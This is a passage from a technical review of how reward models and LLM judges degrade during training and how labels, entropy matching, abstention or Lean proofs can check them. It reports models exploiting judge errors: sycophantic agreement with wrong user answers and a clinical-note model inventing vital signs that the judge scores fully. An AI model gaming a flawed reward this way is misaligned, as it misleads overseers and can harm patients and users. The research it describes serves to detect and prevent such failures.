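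A reward model that gave every response the same score would show no length bias, so a test for length bias alone would miss the problem. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses 300 pairs from RewardBench 2 to test both whether length affects a reward model's scores when the content is the same and whether the model detects when a response strays from the topic. The second test would catch a model that scores everything the same.

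These checks rely on the editor's knowledge that the content hasn't changed, so they fail if the rewriting changes it by accident. They also cover only the features that someone thought to test. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one spurious feature can redirect training toward others that correlate with it. It cites earlier work in which two remedies for length bias weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy. The remedies more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. A developer should therefore compare the judge's preference for length with people's preference rather than with zero.

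Questions with several answers known to be equally good also expose spurious preferences. Differences in quality can't explain why the judge scores one answer higher, so any feature that regularly predicts the winner is one the judge shouldn't be using.

The tolerance for a tie has to match the scale of the scores. In the Wimbledon example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a tolerance of 3 works for Skywork V1, but ArmoRM scores all the answers between 0.031 and 0.084, so the same tolerance would make them all ties. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM's specificity is only 18.7%. Sharpening stretches the scores, so a developer should set the tolerance as a share of the scores' current spread. Known ties are easy to write for factual questions but much harder to find for essays or proofs.

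### How many labels reveal a decline

The most direct check is a random sample of the current policy's responses, with new labels that the developer keeps out of training. Suppose the judge's accuracy was known to be 88%. With 100 labeled pairs, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, so a fall to 65% would be seven standard errors and almost impossible to miss. A fall to 83% is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₀ to p₁ with the usual 5% test, the developer needs about

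n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

labels. With p₀ = 0.88 and p₁ = 0.83, this is about 360. With only 100 labels, the test would detect the fall about a third of the time.

The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators are right on only 75% of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the same decline appears as a drop in measured accuracy from 69% to 66.5%, and the developer needs about 2,700 labels to detect it.

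With a saved copy of the judge from before sharpening, the comparison needs far fewer labels. Both versions can grade the same pairs, and only the pairs on which they disagree need labels. Suppose they disagree on 9% of pairs, with the old version right on 7% and the new one right on 2%, so accuracy has fallen by five points. Labeling about 25 of those disagreements would give the same 80% chance of detecting the decline. This test can't detect errors that both versions make, so it doesn't replace the random sample when the policy has changed.

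*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates how often a model fails by combining a small labeled sample with limits on how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers. The method helps most when labels are scarce, but it requires that the limits still hold. The judge that looks for working once accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. If it now accepts 84% of all solutions, those rates imply that 90% are correct. But in the third row of the table above, it accepts 78% of incorrect solutions, and only half of all solutions are correct.

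### Spending labels where votes mislead most

Developers should estimate accuracy from a random sample of labeled examples. To correct training, they can label whichever examples will affect training most, but those labels usually give a biased estimate of accuracy.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for policies that train on majority votes. Training on the votes first improved the models and then damaged them. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out problems whose majority vote was wrong, which is strong evidence that the wrong votes caused the damage.

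To measure how much one wrong vote matters, they use GRPO's advantages, the normalized rewards on which the policy trains. Let A be the list of advantages computed from the correct answer and Ã the list computed from the vote. The corrective advantage gap is

‖A − Ã‖,

the ordinary distance between the two lists. It is zero if the vote is right. Suppose four of eight solutions share a wrong answer that wins the vote. If none of the other four is right, the gap is 2.8. If two of them are right, it is 5.0, because the vote now also punishes correct solutions. A label is therefore worth most on problems that the policy sometimes solves.

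Computing the gap requires the correct answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it before asking for a label:

1. One small classifier estimates whether each vote is right, using the model's internal activations, the spread of answers and the response lengths.
2. The policy trains on the most reliable votes, with less weight on those that seem less certain.
3. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates how many of the outvoted solutions are correct, which gives an expected gap.
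4. The problems with the largest expected gaps get labels, and the policy skips the rest.

Both classifiers learn from the labels as they arrive. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 models. The middle four methods had labels for 20% of the problems.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only (TTRL) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random labels, votes elsewhere | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
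| Labels on the most uncertain votes, votes elsewhere | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Labels on the largest true gaps, votes elsewhere | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems barely improved on voting, because the policy still trained on the wrong votes for the other problems. CARE beat the method that used the true gaps, which CARE can only estimate, probably because CARE skips doubtful problems. Wang and colleagues found that the other labeling methods did better when the policy trained only on the labeled problems. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from discarding bad votes rather than from choosing better problems to label.

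CARE adds correct answers at the points where the vote would otherwise mislead the policy. It fails if its first classifier marks a wrong vote as reliable. A 20% label budget is also large for tasks where each label needs an expert. The study's stated aim is the best checkpoint of a run, and a developer needs still more labels to identify that checkpoint.

*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) uses fewer labels for image classifiers, at most one for every two batches of 64 images. The method waits for a batch with unusually many confident predictions, then requests a label for the image whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. On ImageNet-K, a set of sketches, its error was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for a method that uses one label per batch and about 58.2% for two methods that use three labels per batch. These differences are small,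 and the timing rule relies on the assumption that confident predictions tend to be right. If a judge has drifted toward favoring longer answers, its confident batches might simply be those in which the answers differ greatly in length.

### Labeling what training would exploit

A judge can be accurate on a policy's usual responses but badly wrong on a few rare ones, which training then makes common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes this with an idealized policy. After training on a judge's score j, the probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βj), where β measures how strongly training follows the judge. Suppose the original policy gives a wrong answer 3% of the time, and the judge scores that answer one point above the right one. With β = 4, training multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about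 55 and raises its probability to 63%. Yet a labeled sample of 100 answers from the original policy would include only about three wrong ones.

Their remedy, envelope sampling, looks for the judge's errors where training would lead:

1. Train a trial policy on the current judge.
2. Sample responses from the trial policy, giving extra weight to those it rarely writes.
3. Label these responses and use the labels to correct the judge.
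4. Return to the original policy and train it on the corrected judge.

The extra weight matters when the judge underrates good responses. The trial policy avoids the responses the judge underrates, so an ordinary sample from it would include almost none of them.

In a test of sycophancy, a model answers 58 trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. The untrained model is wrong 3.1% of the time, and the table shows its error rate after idealized training with β = 4.

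| Judge | No labels | 256 labels, original policy | 256 labels, trial policy | 256 labels, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0% | 37.0% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |

Labels on the original policy's answers barely helped because 97% of them confirmed answers that were already right. However, the test is very favorable to labeling. There are only 116 possible answers, two per question, so many of the 256 labels are repeats. Each label also directly replaces the judge's score for that answer. The experiment shows how much the choice of which responses to label matters, but it doesn't test whether a judge can generalize from a few labels to new responses.

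A second experiment does test generalization. A small model writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewards complete documentation. In one conversation, the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal. The model invents a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other vital signs, and the judge gives the note full marks. Dandapanthula and colleagues gave eight labeled notes to a stronger model, which rewrote the judge's instructions. They then trained the small model with the revised judge.

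When the eight notes came from the original policy, the share of new notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. With envelope samples, it fell to 1.0%. Note quality was 0.651 before training, 0.563 after training with samples from the original policy, and 0.658 with envelope samples, so the main benefit was preventing harm. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians. In a shorter run, plain samples from the trial policy and envelope samples led to 1 and 4 severe fabrications in 192 notes, compared with 29 for samples from the original policy. Plain samples worked about as well as envelope samples and are simpler, so they may be enough for many developers.

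The theory assumes that people's true preferences lie within a certain distance of the judge's scores, an assumption developers usually can't verify. It also assumes that the judge stays fixed after the correction. If the judge resumes sharpening on its own verdicts, it could develop errors that the labels didn't cover.

### Matching the old level of confidence

Some alternatives change the training objective. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, train an image classifier so that its entropies on new images have the same distribution as on the original kind of data. For each new image, their method, POEM, first finds u, the share of original images with lower entropy. If the data hasn't shifted, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

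POEM tests this by placing imaginary bets. After each image, it multiplies its stake by 1 + ε(u − ½), where ε depends only on earlier images. The stake is unlikely to grow much unless the entropies have shifted. The same ε determines the entropy at which training aims, which is that of the original image at rank

u − (ε/2) u (1 − u).

With ε = 1, an image at the 80th percentile gets a target at the 72nd, so the classifier becomes more confident. If recent entropies have been too low, ε is negative and the classifier becomes less confident, a correction that plain entropy minimization can't make.

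In a simple example with two overlapping clouds of points, entropy minimization made the classifier put every point in one category even when the data hadn't changed. POEM left the boundary almost where it was. On ImageNet-C at the strongest corruption level, a vision transformer's accuracy was 51.7% without adaptation, 64.1% with EATA and 67.4% with POEM. With a ResNet, POEM beat EATA by only 0.3 points.

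POEM adds a record of how confident the classifier was on familiar data. The record limits sharpening but contains no information about which new predictions are right. For example, the drifting judge's score gaps before training were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.054. A judge that ranks only by length, with a weight of 0.027, has exactly the same distribution of gaps, and therefore of entropies, but its accuracy is 50%.

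Matching can also be wrong when the data have become harder. If a policy improves until most of its responses are equally good, the judge should return more ties. Bar and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, in which a change in category frequencies triggers unnecessary adaptation. Their monitor may still be useful for deciding when to reset a model or pay for new labels.

### Allowing the judge to abstain

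A judge could also abstain when its verdict is weak, and the policy would then learn nothing from that pair. Suppose a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If the judge is right with probability c, a verdict is worth giving only if c > 4(1 − c), or c > 0.8. Viswanathan and colleagues merge similar scores, which also produces abstentions because responses in the same group get the same reward.

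The developer needs labels to find the confidence cutoff at which the judge is right 80% of the time. Abstaining below that cutoff adds this information to the judge's verdicts, but sharpening can destroy it, because weak verdicts may then clear the old cutoff even though the judge is no more accurate. The developer must therefore choose the cutoff again after each round of sharpening, and even a good cutoff lets confident errors through.

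### Letting a proof decide

For some problems, an outside check can replace the judge's confidence. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a policy write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and proposes the most common answer. Other software translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tries to prove that the answer is right. If it succeeds, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

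A proof attempt can fail even when the answer is correct, because the translation or the proof search can go wrong. The researchers compared several ways to handle these cases. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general tasks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof, otherwise reward the vote | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
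| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

Rewarding the vote after a failed proof was the worst choice, and both Qwen models then solved none of the AIME competition problems. Abstaining was much safer, and ResZero, the method Chen and colleagues recommend, did slightly better still. ResZero gives the winning answer a small penalty and compares the other answers with one another.

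Suppose five solutions answer A, two answer B and one answers C, and no proof of A succeeds. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, ResZero gives about 0.11 to each B, −0.20 to C and almost zero to each A. The policy therefore learns to favor B, although nobody has checked B either. If A was right and only the translation failed, this pushes the policy toward a wrong answer. The averages suggest that such cases did less harm than giving no feedback at all, at least on these problems.

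The proof adds information that doesn't depend on the policy's confidence, but the whole checking process is less reliable than a Lean proof. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. It accepted 88.0% of correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. The mistakes arise mainly before the proof, for example when the Lean statement doesn't match the original problem. If a certain kind of answer often led to a faulty but provable statement, a policy could learn to produce it. The method also needs tasks with a formal statement to prove, which excludes most essays, advice and conversation.
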